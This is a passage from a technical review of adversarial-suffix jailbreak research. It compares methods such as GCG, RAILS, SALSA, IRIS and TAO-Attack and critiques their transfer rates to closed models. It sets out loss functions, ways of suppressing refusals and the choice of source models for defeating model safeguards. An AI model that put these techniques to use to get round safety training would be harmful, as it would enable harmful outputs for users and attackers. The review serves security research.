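Adding the Guanaco models raised the success rate on four of the five closed models and lowered it on GPT-4. The largest change was on Claude 1, where the number of successful requests rose from about 10 to about 146 out of 388. On Claude 2, it rose from zero to about 7.

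These figures compare one suffix with the better of two, and each search depends on random choices, so the effect of the extra source models is hard to separate from luck. The table doesn't show how far apart the two Vicuna suffixes were. Testing on 388 requests gives a fairly precise success rate for a given suffix, but it doesn't show how much that rate would vary if someone repeated the search. Reporting the better Vicuna suffix for each closed model also favours the smaller source set, so if anything, the gains from Guanaco look smaller and the loss on GPT-4 looks larger than they would in a comparison of averages. Only the change on Claude 1 looks too large to be explained by this kind of selection, and even there the evidence is a single suffix. Meade and colleagues later found that suffixes of this kind transferred inconsistently.

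The results for open models don't help with this question. Several of these models answered nearly every request, but the published chart doesn't separate the two source sets. The paper's text describes the plotted rates as the best of the three suffixes, while the caption describes them as an average.

The last two rows of the table measure ways of combining finished suffixes, not joint search itself. For the fifth row, Zou and colleagues joined their three finished suffixes end to end into one long suffix, without further search. This helped greatly on GPT-3.5, but on GPT-4 and PaLM-2 the long suffix did worse than the shorter Vicuna and Guanaco suffix. They report that GPT-4 more often failed to understand the longer input and asked for clarification. The "Ensemble" row is an any-of-k rate, with the long suffix as the fourth attempt.

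This matters when people quote the paper, because its headline figures come from multiple attempts and aren't consistent. The introduction gives success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The discussion of results gives 87.9% on GPT-3.5 and 53.6% on GPT-4, but the highest figures in the table are 86.6% and 46.9%. The discussion also attributes its figures to suffixes found on the two Vicuna models, and the table lists only 34.3% on GPT-3.5 and 34.5% on GPT-4 for those suffixes. For a single attempt with one suffix from a joint search, the best results are 47.4% on GPT-3.5 and 34.5% on GPT-4.

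The suffixes with the lowest loss didn't always transfer best. Zou and colleagues found that success on closed models rose during the first half of the four-model run and then declined, which suggests that even joint search can overfit its source models.

### Combining models with different tokenizers

Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, get around the tokenizer problem by doing without gradients. Their method, RAILS (Random Iterative Local Search), replaces tokens at random, measures the loss of each resulting string, keeps the best one and repeats. Each source model splits a candidate with its own tokenizer, and the search only needs the resulting losses. It combines them as a weighted sum:

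J(s) = Σⱼ wⱼ Lⱼ(s)

As the search runs, it gives more weight to models that the current suffix doesn't yet break, which addresses the problem of lopsided suffixes. In the example above, doubling model B's weight gives the three candidates scores of 6.2, 4.0 and 4.7, so the search picks the balanced second candidate.

In a direct attack on Llama 2 with the same number of loss evaluations, random replacement did about as well as a search guided by gradients. The basic form of RAILS succeeded on 42% of requests and GCG on 45%, a difference within the margin of error. The full method reached 80%, mainly because of how it selects prompts after the search. It records every candidate and picks 100, half for their low loss and half from different points in the search. It then generates replies to these from the source model, and a judge model identifies the prompts that produce harmful answers. Up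 to 20 of those go on to the final test.

RAILS still reached 78% on Llama 2 with only one prompt in the final test. But this prompt had already passed a trial on the same model, so the figure isn't comparable with GCG's. Selection is fairer in a transfer test, because the trials run only on source models. The final test still allows up to 20 attempts per request, however. RAILS also searches separately for each request, whereas each suffix in the 2023 experiment had to work for all requests.

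Nurlanov and colleagues compared nine sets of source models on three closed models. The rates below are any-of-20.

| Source models | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 51.2% | 9.8% | 4.9% |
| Qwen | 70.7% | 9.8% | 22.0% |
| Llama 2 | 68.3% | 14.6% | 31.7% |
| Llama 3 | 51.2% | 14.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 2 + Vicuna | 70.7% | 12.2% | 34.1% |
| Vicuna + Qwen | 78.0% | 12.2% | 34.1% |
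| Llama 2 + Qwen | 78.0% | 14.6% | 46.3% |
| Llama 2 + Vicuna + Qwen | 82.9% | 12.2% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3 + Vicuna + Qwen | 61.0% | 22.0% | 41.5% |

The paper's main results are 82.9% on GPT-3.5, 22.0% on GPT-4 and 51.2% on Gemini, but no single set of source models achieved all three. The GPT-4 result comes from the set with Llama 3, and the other two come from the set with Llama 2. The Llama 2 set scored 12.2% on GPT-4, below the 19.5% that the paper lists for GCG.

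The test set probably had 41 requests, since all these percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 41. If so, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3 raised the count on GPT-4 from 5 requests to 9, but lowered it on GPT-3.5 from 34 to 25. None of the other joint searches beat the best single source model on GPT-4. The evidence that joint search helps is stronger on Gemini, where the count rose from 13 requests with Llama 2 alone to 21 with all three models. Some of that gain could come from the joint searches running for more steps than the single-model ones.

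The comparison with earlier methods also needs care. The paper lists 53.5% for GCG on GPT-3.5, against 82.9% for RAILS, and elsewhere describes GCG as a method that gets one attempt. If each of 20 prompts had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 83%. The real attempts are certainly not independent, so this calculation doesn't establish RAILS's single-attempt rate, but that rate could be far lower than 82.9%. The closed models were also old by 2026, and the results don't show how RAILS would do against current ones.

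Nurlanov and colleagues conclude that suffixes transfer mainly because the search spans several tokenizers. In their experiments, though, a source model with a different tokenizer also has a different architecture, training data and safety training. As evidence for their explanation, they measured how consistently different tokenizers split the finished suffixes. On average, the tokenizers agreed on 84.0% of tokens in suffixes from joint searches and 81.1% in suffixes from single models. This three-point difference seems too small to explain much of the gain.

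Their own figures give another reason to doubt that agreement between tokenizers decides how well suffixes transfer. Qwen and Llama 3 split the suffixes almost exactly as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 do, while Llama 2 splits them somewhat differently. Yet on GPT-3.5, suffixes from Llama 2 did about as well as Qwen's and better than Llama 3's. On GPT-4, they matched Llama 3's and did slightly better than Qwen's.

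### Learning from suffixes that worked

A GCG run tests many candidate suffixes and discards nearly all of them. Liao and Sun noticed that many of the discarded suffixes also broke the source model, even though their loss was higher. They trained a language model, AmpleGCG, on these successes so that it could write new suffixes for a request in seconds. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (Kumar, Liao and colleagues, 2024) improved the system by using far more training data, selected with a stricter judge.

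For attacks on closed models, Kumar and colleagues searched jointly on the four Vicuna and Guanaco models from the 2023 experiment and kept only the suffixes that broke all four. This is stricter than requiring a low total loss, which a suffix can achieve by working very well on three models while failing on the fourth. The training set had about five million pairs of requests and suffixes, drawn from 366 requests.

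They tested the generator on 50 requests, with up to 200 suffixes for each, and counted an answer as harmful only if two judges agreed. It drew harmful answers to 96% of requests on GPT-3.5, 12% on GPT-4 and 18% on GPT-4o. With the same number of attempts, the older AmpleGCG reached 6% on GPT-4 and 16% on GPT-4o, a difference of three requests and one request respectively. The paper's claim to have more than tripled the success rate on GPT-4 is based on a variant that adds an affirmative phrase after each suffix and reached 22%. Adding the phrase didn't help the older system.

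These tests can't isolate the value of joint search, because both generators learned from the same four source models. *SALSA* (Rajput and colleagues, 2026) later trained two versions of AmpleGCG-Plus and tested them on 100 requests to GPT-4o, with 100 suffixes per request. The version trained only on Llama 2 suffixes succeeded on one request, and the version also trained on Vicuna and Guanaco suffixes succeeded on 22. This gap is unlikely to be chance, but it might come from having better source models rather than more of them, or from the requirement that a suffix jailbreak several models before it enters the training data.

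Rajput and colleagues' own method, SALSA, also combines several source models, but without joint search. It starts from 1,686 suffixes that other researchers had found with GCG, each by searching on a single model: 1,274 on a small Gemma 2 model, 299 on Qwen 2.5 and 113 on Llama 3.1. A small neural network called a variational autoencoder learns to compress each suffix into a list of numbers and to rebuild it from that list. Once trained, it can turn a random list of numbers into a new suffix. The network isn't given the request, so any suffix it produces can go with any request.

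With 100 attempts per request, SALSA succeeded on 99% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 45% of requests to GPT-4o, although its individual suffixes are weak. The table below shows its success rate on Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters by number of attempts. The last column gives the expected rate if each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success.

| Attempts per request | SALSA | Independent 5% chances |
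|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 15 | 48% | 54% |
| 25 | 73% | 72% |
| 50 | 84% | 92% |
| 100 | 96% | 99% |

The two columns are close, particularly up to 25 attempts. The high rate at 100 attempts therefore seems to come from trying many weak suffixes rather than from finding any strong ones. Above 25 attempts, the observed rate is somewhat lower than the rate in the other column, as it would be if a few requests were harder than the rest.

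A more informative experiment skipped the generator and drew 100 suffixes at random from the original 1,686, which broke 32% of requests on GPT-4o. SALSA broke 45%, but Rajput and colleagues tested each method on only 100 requests, and the confidence intervals overlap. A standard test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.06. (The paper's p-value below 0.001 is for the comparison with AmpleGCG-Plus.) An attacker with enough attempts can therefore get most of SALSA's success on GPT-4o from ordinary GCG suffixes. The comparison does not include 100 strings of random text, which would show how much of the 32% depends on GCG's search.

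Rajput and colleagues credit part of the result to using three model families. But three quarters of their suffixes came from one Gemma model. They didn't test the suffixes from each source separately, so the Gemma suffixes might have done as well on their own.

### Number, diversity or kinship

Adding a source model makes the set of source models larger and usually more varied, and may also make it more similar to the unseen model. Text experiments rarely change one of these factors without the others. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) is the clearest attempt to separate them. It searched for images that would make models accepting both images and text comply with harmful requests.

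The first joint searches used three sets of eight models. Each resulting image jailbroke all eight models in its set but none outside it. Using more source models did not by itself make the images transfer, even though the sets included various language models and image-processing components.

They then used nine nearly identical models, each differing from a common design in one detail of training. They held one out as the unseen model and searched on one, two or all eight of the others. Transfer increased with the number of source models, and with eight it was close to the maximum possible. The exception was a model trained in two stages instead of one. Even prompts optimized on all eight of the others did not transfer to it. In these experiments, more source models helped only when they closely resembled the target.

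The result may not hold for text. Schaeffer and colleagues found that breaking eight models with one image took about as many steps as breaking one, and reached the same loss. An image has very many pixels to adjust, so a single image may be able to exploit a different weakness in each source model. A short suffix has much less room for this, and joint search may be more likely to push it towards a weakness that the models share. Schaeffer and colleagues also contrast their failures with the successful transfer of text suffixes.

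For text, there is also good evidence that a source model's resemblance to the target affects transfer. Angell and colleagues increased transfer by training a single source model to imitate its target. The probes in *One Leak Away* predicted transfer to an unseen fine-tuned version of a Llama 2 model with about 75% accuracy or higher. *Global Challenge for Safe and Secure LLMs Track 1* (2024), a report on a jailbreaking competition, describes an entry that chose its source models by comparing their outputs with the target's. It reports more transfer when the source models' training was more similar to the target's. This is consistent with the other results, though a competition entry is a much less controlled test.

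Most of the evidence for using diverse source models comes from the RAILS results. The Vicuna model in those tests is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and combining the two changed the count by only one request on each closed model, compared with the better of the two alone. Combining Llama 2 with Qwen, which comes from a different family, gained three requests on GPT-3.5, six on Gemini and none on GPT-4. Combining Vicuna with Qwen gained three on GPT-3.5, five on Gemini and one on GPT-4. The numbers are small, but a second source model seems more useful when it differs from the first.

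This is compatible with the evidence for kinship, because kinship is about how similar the source models are to the unseen model, not to one another. Someone who knows little about the unseen model can't tell which source models resemble it, and a varied set is more likely to include one that does. A varied set might also help by ruling out suffixes that depend on features specific to one model family. To tell these explanations apart, a study would need to compare sets of equal size that differ only in variety, running several searches on each with the same total compute. None of these studies made that comparison.

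A source model's resistance to attack may also affect transfer. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes from a more resistant Llama model transferred better to a less resistant Qwen model than the reverse. The RAILS results partly support this. On Gemini, the easily broken Vicuna was the weakest single source and the more resistant Llama 2 was the best. But Llama 3, which is also hard to break with GCG, did no better than Vicuna on GPT-3.5. AmpleGCG-Plus had only one success in 100 on GPT-4o, and that came from training on Llama 2 alone, so a resistant source model doesn't guarantee transfer.

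## Choosing the target string and the loss

Joint search scores each suffix on several models. Other researchers keep a single source model and change the target string or the loss. They suspect that the standard target, an affirmative opening that repeats the request, leads the search to suffixes that work only on the source model. Their methods raise success rates, often by a lot, but most of them change something else along with the loss, and some of the largest gains are on the source model rather than on unseen models.

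### What the affirmative opening misses

The token-forcing loss favours one exact string, but a model can often comply in different words. If asked to describe a teapot, it could answer "Sure, here is a short description of a teapot" or "A teapot is a pot with a spout". If the target is the first sentence, the search may discard a suffix that produces the second.

The loss also doesn't measure what follows the target. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on a Gemma model in which GCG found a suffix that gave the target a probability of more than 60%, but the model began with the target and then finished its reply harmlessly. The paper also reports replies that opened with a refusal and answered the request anyway, which a loss based on the opening doesn't count as successes.

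Geisler and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent because a lower value doesn't always mean a stronger attack, so even a search that finds the lowest possible loss can return a suffix that fails. Liao and Sun's work supports this, since they observed that many suffixes with a higher loss also broke the source model.

These faults already lower success on the source model, and they may do more harm on an unseen model, which tends to start its answers differently. Any suffix tokens that serve only to make the source model use particular words may have no effect on another model.

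### Two unnecessary constraints

*Guiding not Forcing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds a method on this idea. It treats all the prompts that jailbreak a given model as a region. The regions of two models overlap, and a prompt in the overlap works on both. GCG searches only the part of the source model's region where the model also produces the target string, and much of that part may lie outside the overlap. Yang and colleagues attribute this to two features of the loss.

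One is the *response pattern constraint*, the demand that the model use the target's words instead of its own. Let L(s) be the token-forcing loss on the target string, and let L\*(s) be the same kind of loss computed on the words the model would actually use once jailbroken. The constraint is the difference:

L_pattern(s) = L(s) − L\*(s)

Suppose a suffix already makes the model describe a teapot in its own words. If the loss is 1.0 on those words and 6.0 on the target, L_pattern is 5.0, and GCG will keep changing the suffix to reduce L_pattern even though the suffix already works.

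The other is the *token tail constraint*, the demand that the model get the later words right as well. A few opening tokens are often enough to commit the model to answering, so Yang and colleagues split the loss at that point:

L\*(s) = L_open(s) + L_tail(s)

The full loss is therefore L_open + L_tail + L_pattern, and they want the search to minimize only L_open.

The tail can easily dominate. The target "Sure, here is a short description of a teapot" has ten tokens if the comma counts as one. Suppose its total loss is 6.0 and the first three tokens, "Sure, here", account for 1.5. The other seven account for 4.5, so three quarters of the loss that the search can still remove lies in the later words. Now compare two possible replacements:

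| Replacement | First three tokens | Other seven tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| "kettle" | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| "saucer" | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

GCG picks "saucer", which has the lower total loss but leaves the probability of the opening at 22%. A search that scores only the first three tokens picks "kettle", which raises that probability to 61%.

Models also differ in the later words for reasons unrelated to safety. When Yang and colleagues asked several models for numbered steps in a given layout, Llama 3 and Gemma tended to put the step labels in bold, while Llama 2 and Yi left them plain. Llama 3 and Yi also put a blank line before the first step, and Llama 2 didn't. A search on Llama 3 with a plain target has to find tokens that override the model's tendency to use bold, and those tokens have no obvious use on any other model.

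Yang and colleagues compute the loss only on the start of the target, which removes the constraint on its tail. To remove the pattern constraint, they write the target into the prompt, telling the model how to begin so that its reply should match. This second step changes the prompt as well as the loss, and the added text also appears in the prompts sent to unseen models. Their method also puts the optimized string before the request, whereas GCG puts it after.

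### Testing the constraints separately

The experiments used HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests with its own judge model. Yang and colleagues searched for one string on 20 requests, tested it on 200, and repeated each search three times. Their baseline was GCG with an opening chosen to suit each source model. The table gives average success rates on the source model and on seven unseen models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

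| Version | Llama 3 (source) | Unseen models | Llama 2 (source) | Unseen models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG baseline | 31.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% | 20.5% |
| Tail constraint removed | 25.8% | 14.1% | 20.7% | 18.6% |
| Pattern constraint removed | 51.0% | 44.8% | 81.7% | 49.3% |
| Both removed | 85.2% | 50.3% | 77.8% | 49.9% |

These gains were measured on unseen models using a single string, without picking the best of several attempts, so they are better evidence than many results in this field. But writing the target into the prompt accounts on its own for more than four fifths of the gain in transfer from Llama 3 and nearly all of the gain from Llama 2. Shortening the loss without changing the prompt slightly lowered transfer from both.

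The comparison does not include the added instruction alone, without a searched string. Telling a model how to begin its response is itself a handwritten jailbreak. The short version that Zou and colleagues used as a baseline raised success on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by four or five points. A fuller instruction might raise it more, and might also make the prompt easier to understand. In an example from Yang and colleagues, GPT-4 and Vicuna said the text of the plain GCG prompt was unclear, rather than refusing the request.

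Once the target is in the prompt, shortening the loss seems to help against models that are harder to jailbreak, at least when Llama 3 is the source. Success rose from 4.7% to 21.0% on Llama 2 and from 4.5% to 10.7% on Gemma, while success on the more compliant Qwen2 and Vicuna models stayed at about 88%. With Llama 2 as the source, the shorter loss made little difference. Yang and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 already tends to use the target's layout. This explanation fits their account of the tail, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

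The results are quite uncertain because each version had only three searches. The 4.7% on Llama 2 has a standard deviation of 8.1 points, so one run probably did much better than the others. In a separate test of how many target tokens to include, Yang and colleagues report 2.5% on Llama 2 and 71.8% on Llama 3 for the full target. The ablation gives 4.7% and 51.0% under what seem to be the same conditions. The shorter loss does better in both sets of figures, but the size of its advantage on the source model differs between them.

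Even the full method transfers poorly to the more resistant models. Strings found on Llama 2 worked on 5.2% of requests to Llama 3, compared with 2.5% for the baseline.

### Different templates and different weights

I-GCG, a method by Jia and colleagues, still uses a fixed target but varies the wording. Some of its targets have the model describe its own reply as harmful. The method also replaces several tokens per step and starts hard searches from suffixes that worked on easy requests. *TAO-Attack* reports that I-GCG succeeded on all requests to Llama 2, compared with 54% for GCG. When I-GCG started from a fixed string instead, its success rate on Llama 2 was 68%, even with up to 1,000 steps per request, so the starting suffixes probably contributed a lot.

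In the same paper, I-GCG's suffixes did no better than GCG's on unseen models. Suffixes found on Vicuna by either method worked on 30% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and on none to GPT-4 Turbo. On two Gemini models, each method scored 4% on one and 0% on the other. The developers of a rival method ran this comparison with one suffix per method, but the results give no sign that the new templates improve transfer.

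A search can also keep every token of the target and change how much each one counts. Wang and Qi (2025), in *Augmented Adversarial Trigger Learning*, do this in a method called ATLA. If Lᵢ is the loss on the i-th token of the target, they minimize a weighted sum:

L_ATLA(s) = Σᵢ wᵢ Lᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(Lᵢ / α) / Σⱼ exp(Lⱼ / α)

Tokens that the model finds unlikely get more weight, and a smaller α makes the differences larger. The tokens in the earlier target, "Teapots hold tea", had probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. With α = 1, each weight is proportional to one divided by the probability, so the weights are 0.28, 0.55 and 0.17. The second token has more than half of the total weight, compared with a third in a plain average.

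Wang and Qi found that the tokens with the highest loss are mostly words and marks that set the format of a reply, such as "Sure" and "Step". Because these tokens vary little between requests, Wang and Qi argue that a suffix tuned to produce them will work on many requests, even if the search used only one.

This partly conflicts with the results of Yang and colleagues. Both methods reduce the influence of request-specific words on the search, but they treat formatting in opposite ways. Yang and colleagues drop later format tokens because models format their responses differently, while ATLA gives those tokens extra weight when the source model is unlikely to produce them. If these formatting differences limit transfer, ATLA should help more with new requests on the same model than with new models.

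The results are consistent with that. On Llama 2, ATLA raised the success rate from 66% to 99.5% and cut the average number of search steps from 534 to 41. Its gains on unseen models were much smaller:

| Searched on → tried on | GCG | ATLA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 → Vicuna | 85.7% | 92.9% |
| Llama 2 → GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25.3% | 31.7% |
| Mistral → Vicuna | 88.2% | 87.8% |
| Mistral → GPT-3.5 Turbo | 24.6% | 29.4% |

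These figures are averages over 100 suffixes, each tried on 100 requests, so they reflect what a typical search produces. That makes the small gains more believable than larger gains based on a single suffix. But the weighting can't be credited with all of the gains, because ATLA also builds its target from a different template, one that introduces numbered steps, and adds a term that makes the word "I" less likely, since most refusals contain it. Wang and Qi tested the weighting and the added term separately, and each helped, but only on the source models.

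### Searching for the first token first

DeGCG, the two-stage search by Liu and colleagues, starts with the shortest possible target, a single affirmative token. One token is easier to make likely than a whole sentence, and the resulting suffix is a better starting point than an arbitrary string. A variant that alternates between this target and one specific to the request succeeded on 39.0% of held-out requests for Llama 2, twice the rate of plain GCG.

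Liu and colleagues use "cross-model transfer" for cases where the starting suffix comes from a different model. The second stage still searches on the model under attack, so this is a direct attack with a warm start. A test of transfer would use the first-stage suffix on the new model unchanged.

The warm start suggests that some of what a suffix exploits carries over between models, but a suffix can shorten a later search by many steps even if it cannot jailbreak any model itself.

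### Penalizing refusal

Another group of methods keeps a target and adds a penalty for signs of refusal. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, apply the penalty inside the model, using the refusal direction. Their loss, called IRIS, has two terms:

L_IRIS(s) = −(1 − β) log p(y | x, s) + β Σₕ (r · h)²

Here r is the refusal direction, h ranges over the model's activations at the last input token, and β sets the balance between the terms. In the earlier two-number example, the suffix reduced the activation's component along the refusal direction from 4 to 1, which would reduce its contribution to the penalty from 16 to 1. Because the component is squared, −4 adds as much to the penalty as 4, so minimizing the penalty moves the component toward zero rather than making it as negative as possible.

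IRIS also changes the target y. Huang and colleagues edit the source model's activations to disable refusal, record its reply to the request, and use that reply as the target. This addresses the response pattern constraint more directly than an instruction in the prompt does, because the model generated the target itself.

With Llama 3 as the source and a separate search for each request, using the IRIS loss raised GCG's success rate on unseen models from 12% to 82% for Vicuna and from 8% to 90% for one of the Mistral models. For Llama 2, the rate rose only from 0% to 8%.

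Huang and colleagues also tested single suffixes on 50 new requests to closed models. Adding the IRIS loss to GCG raised its success on GPT-4o from 2% to 22%. Adding it to AutoDAN, which evolves a handwritten jailbreak by trial and selection, raised success on the same model from 56% to 76%. The paper's abstract reports the 76%, but most of that comes from AutoDAN and its handwritten starting point. The loss helped both search methods, which is good evidence that its effect doesn't depend on the details of GCG. But on a Mistral model trained with a defence called circuit breaking, it lowered AutoDAN's success from 70% to 56%.

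Huang and colleagues' choice of suffix complicates these results. They ran 50 searches, one for each training request, and kept the suffix that worked on the most training requests. Their definition of the best suffix depends on the target model's replies, so the choice appears to use feedback from the supposedly unseen model. A strict definition of transfer would exclude this mild form of search.

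This kind of selection can matter as much as a new loss. When Huang and colleagues used the best of 50 plain GCG suffixes for every request, instead of each request's own suffix, the best transfer rate to a Mistral model rose from 22% to 82%. They chose and tested the suffix on the same requests, which inflates the result. Still, a 60-point rise with no change to the loss shows that suffixes vary widely in how well they transfer. Success rates also differed considerably when they restarted GCG with ten random seeds.

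Their separate tests of the new target and the penalty cover only the source model, Llama 3. GCG succeeded on 2% of requests with neither change, 50% with the penalty and the stock opening, and 58% with both changes. The penalty therefore accounts for most of the improvement on Llama 3, but showing whether it also explains the transfer would require the same comparison on unseen models.

The regressions by Ball and colleagues give some reason to think it does, since suffixes that moved activations further from refusal transferred better from Llama 3.2 to Qwen. *Don't Say No* (Zhou, Lou and colleagues, 2025) uses a related loss that combines refusal suppression with a cosine decay schedule, and also claims strong transfer to black-box models.

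*Not All Turns Matter* (2026), which trains a language model to conduct jailbreaks over several turns of conversation, reports a result in the opposite direction. A moderate penalty for refusals raised the attacker's average success on the model it trained against from 87.8% to 90.8%, but lowered its success on other models. With the penalty, the attacker moved to aggressive prompts earlier in the conversation. This setting differs from suffix search, and the penalty applies to refusals in a conversation rather than to activations, but the result shows that suppressing one model's refusals more effectively can make an attack work less well on others.

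### A loss in two stages

The method in *TAO-Attack* penalizes refusals in the text and not in the activations. It first collects several refusals from the source model by sending it the request with random suffixes. The search then minimizes

L₁(s) = −log p(target | x, s) + α log p(refusal | x, s, target)

The added term decreases as the model becomes less likely to refuse after producing the target. The search tries to make one collected refusal less likely at a time and moves to the next when progress stops.

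Once the model's reply begins with the target, the search switches to a second loss, which penalizes whatever the model currently writes after the target instead of the stored refusal. This is meant to escape replies that start as asked but turn out harmless, like the Gemma reply that Geisler and colleagues describe. The second loss doesn't favour any particular replacement. If refusals return for several steps in a row, the search goes back to the first loss.

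The paper tests transfer with a single suffix for each method, found on Vicuna using 25 requests.

| Method | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 30% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| I-GCG | 30% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| *TAO-Attack* | 82% | 8% | 6% | 4% |

The new method's highest rate, 82%, is on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is closely related to the source model because Vicuna learned from ChatGPT's replies. On the other three models, its rates are between 4% and 8%, and on Gemini 2 it only ties with I-GCG. All the percentages are even numbers, which is consistent with 50 test requests. If so, 8% on GPT-4 Turbo means four requests, and the lead over GCG on Gemini 1.5 is one. The test set also included the 25 requests used in the search.

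Besides the loss, the method also changes how replacement tokens are shortlisted, favoring tokens that move the input in the direction of the gradient over tokens that move it far. An ablation on the source model separates the effects of some of these changes. The new shortlisting rule raised success from 55% to 65%, and replacing I-GCG's template with the refusal penalty raised it from 65% to 100%. Adding the second stage only shortened the search slightly, from 261 steps to 243 on average. There is no such ablation for unseen models, so the jump from 30% to 82% on GPT-3.5 Turbo could come from the loss, from the shortlisting rule, or partly from luck with one suffix.

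### Rewarding the whole answer

Geisler and colleagues give up the fixed target as the thing to optimize. Their search tries to maximize the average reward of the model's replies:

E[R] = Σᵧ p(y | x, s) R(y)

The sum runs over all possible replies y, and R(y) is a judge model's estimate of the probability that y is harmful. If the judge is well calibrated, the average equals the probability of a harmful answer, which is what an attacker wants to maximize. Nobody can add up all possible replies, so the search samples a few at each step and estimates the gradient with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning technique. It weights each sampled reply by its reward minus the average reward of the others.

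Suppose the judge scores descriptions of a teapot, and three replies get 0.9, 0.3 and 0. Each reply's weight is its score minus the average of the other two, so the weights are 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75, 0.3 − 0.45 = −0.15 and 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. The search looks for a suffix that makes the best reply more likely and the other two less likely, whatever their wording. The old affirmative opening stays among the samples as a seed, because early in a search the model produces hardly any harmful replies to learn from.

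On HarmBench, the new objective raised GCG's success rate from 35% to 73% on Llama 3, from 32% to 56% on Llama 2 and from 86% to 95% on Vicuna. On a version of Llama 3 protected by circuit breaking, it raised the rate from 2% to 23%. The 50% reported in the abstract for the protected model comes from searches seeded with harmful replies from the unprotected model, and it covers only requests on which the attack had succeeded against the unprotected model.

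In the GCG experiments, the same judge guided the search and scored the final replies, so some of the gain could come from exploiting the judge's mistakes. This is less worrying because Geisler and colleagues also ran experiments with a different search method and separate judges for searching and scoring. The success rate still rose from 57% to 69% on Llama 3 and by 26 to 30 points on two Gemma models, but only from 17% to 22% on Llama 2.

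This comparison isolates the loss better than most of the others because the underlying search settings stayed the same, although the new version of GCG also adds rules about which candidates to accept and which prompt to return at the end. One experiment showed that the loss matters when choosing among candidates. Using the new objective only for that choice, and the old loss to shortlist tokens, still gave a large improvement. Even when token replacements were proposed at random, choosing among them with the new objective did much better than ordinary GCG.

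All these results are for models that the search ran on, and Geisler and colleagues present the work as a study of white-box attacks. The objective might help transfer because it accepts any harmful answer, which removes the response pattern constraint without adding an instruction to the prompt. But it also adapts the suffix to the replies that one particular model tends to give, which could hurt transfer if an unseen model tends to reply differently.

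### Comparing the gains on closed models

All the methods tested on closed models include results for GPT-3.5, and most also include results for GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo. Each pair of figures below gives the success rate with the older loss first and with the new method second.

| Method and source model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, Llama 3 | 46.8% → 72.2% | 5.8% → 13.5% | Target written into the prompt |
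| Yang and colleagues, Llama 2 | 57.3% → 80.2% | 6.7% → 16.7% | Target written into the prompt |
| Wang and Qi, Llama 2 | 25.3% → 31.7% | not reported | New target text |
| Huang and colleagues, GCG on Llama 3 | 20% → 86% | 0% → 30% | New target text |
| Huang and colleagues, AutoDAN on Llama 3 | 72% → 90% | 14% → 52% | New target text |
| *TAO-Attack*, Vicuna | 30% → 82% | 0% → 8% | New search rule |

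Every method does better than its own baseline on GPT-3.5, but the baselines differ widely. Versions of GCG run on Llama 3 scored 46.8% in one paper and 20% in another. The papers use different requests, judges and numbers of training requests, and Yang and colleagues fitted the opening to the source model. Readers therefore can't compare the new methods' final rates across rows.

The increases on GPT-4 are mostly smaller. For GCG-style suffixes, only the refusal penalty raises the success rate above 17%, and that result may be partly due to choosing the best of 50 suffixes. Huang and colleagues also tested some of OpenAI's early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. With AutoDAN as the search method, the IRIS loss raised success on o3-mini from 28% to 66% with one suffix. SCAV, another attack that uses a model's internal activations, reached 40%. When each request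 could use any of 50 suffixes, IRIS reached 78% and SCAV 80%. The IRIS loss seems to have made it easier to find one suffix that works on many requests, but it gave no advantage over SCAV when an attacker could try all 50.

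## Requiring fluent or low-perplexity text

The losses described so far score only the model's reply, so the suffix can be gibberish. Another group of methods also requires the prompt to read like ordinary text. Papers on these methods report better transfer than GCG, often by a wide margin. But the methods also differ from GCG in prompt length, content and search procedure, so the gains may have little to do with fluency.

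### Perplexity

Researchers usually measure fluency by perplexity, which reflects how well a language model predicts a text. For a text with tokens s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, it is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

PPL(s) = exp( −(1/n) Σₜ log p(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁) )

Suppose each word of "the teapot is warm" is one token and a model gives the four tokens probabilities of 0.25, 0.5, 0.125 and 0.25. Their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of its inverse, 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had chosen each word from four equally likely ones. If the last word is "Tuesday" instead, with a probability of 0.001, the perplexity rises to about 16.

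A text's perplexity depends on the model used to measure it. *AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used a Vicuna model and measured an average perplexity of 287,884 for GCG suffixes found on a smaller Vicuna. *LARGO* (Li, Wang and Mao, 2025) used GPT-2 and measured between about 3,000 and 4,600 for GCG suffixes found on other models. Even if the suffixes had been the same, these figures wouldn't be comparable because the two papers measured perplexity with different models.

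### What the search gives up

The simplest way to require fluency is to add a term to the loss. Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrompter*, write the objective as

L_total(s) = L(s) + λ F(s), where F(s) = −Σₜ log p₀(sₜ | x, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁)

L(s) is the loss on the target string, and F(s) is low when an ordinary language model, p₀, assigns the suffix high probability given the request. λ sets the weight on fluency.

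Suppose a search for a description of a teapot is choosing between two suffixes, and λ is 0.1.

| Suffix | Target loss L | Fluency term F | L + 0.1 F |
|---|---|---|---|
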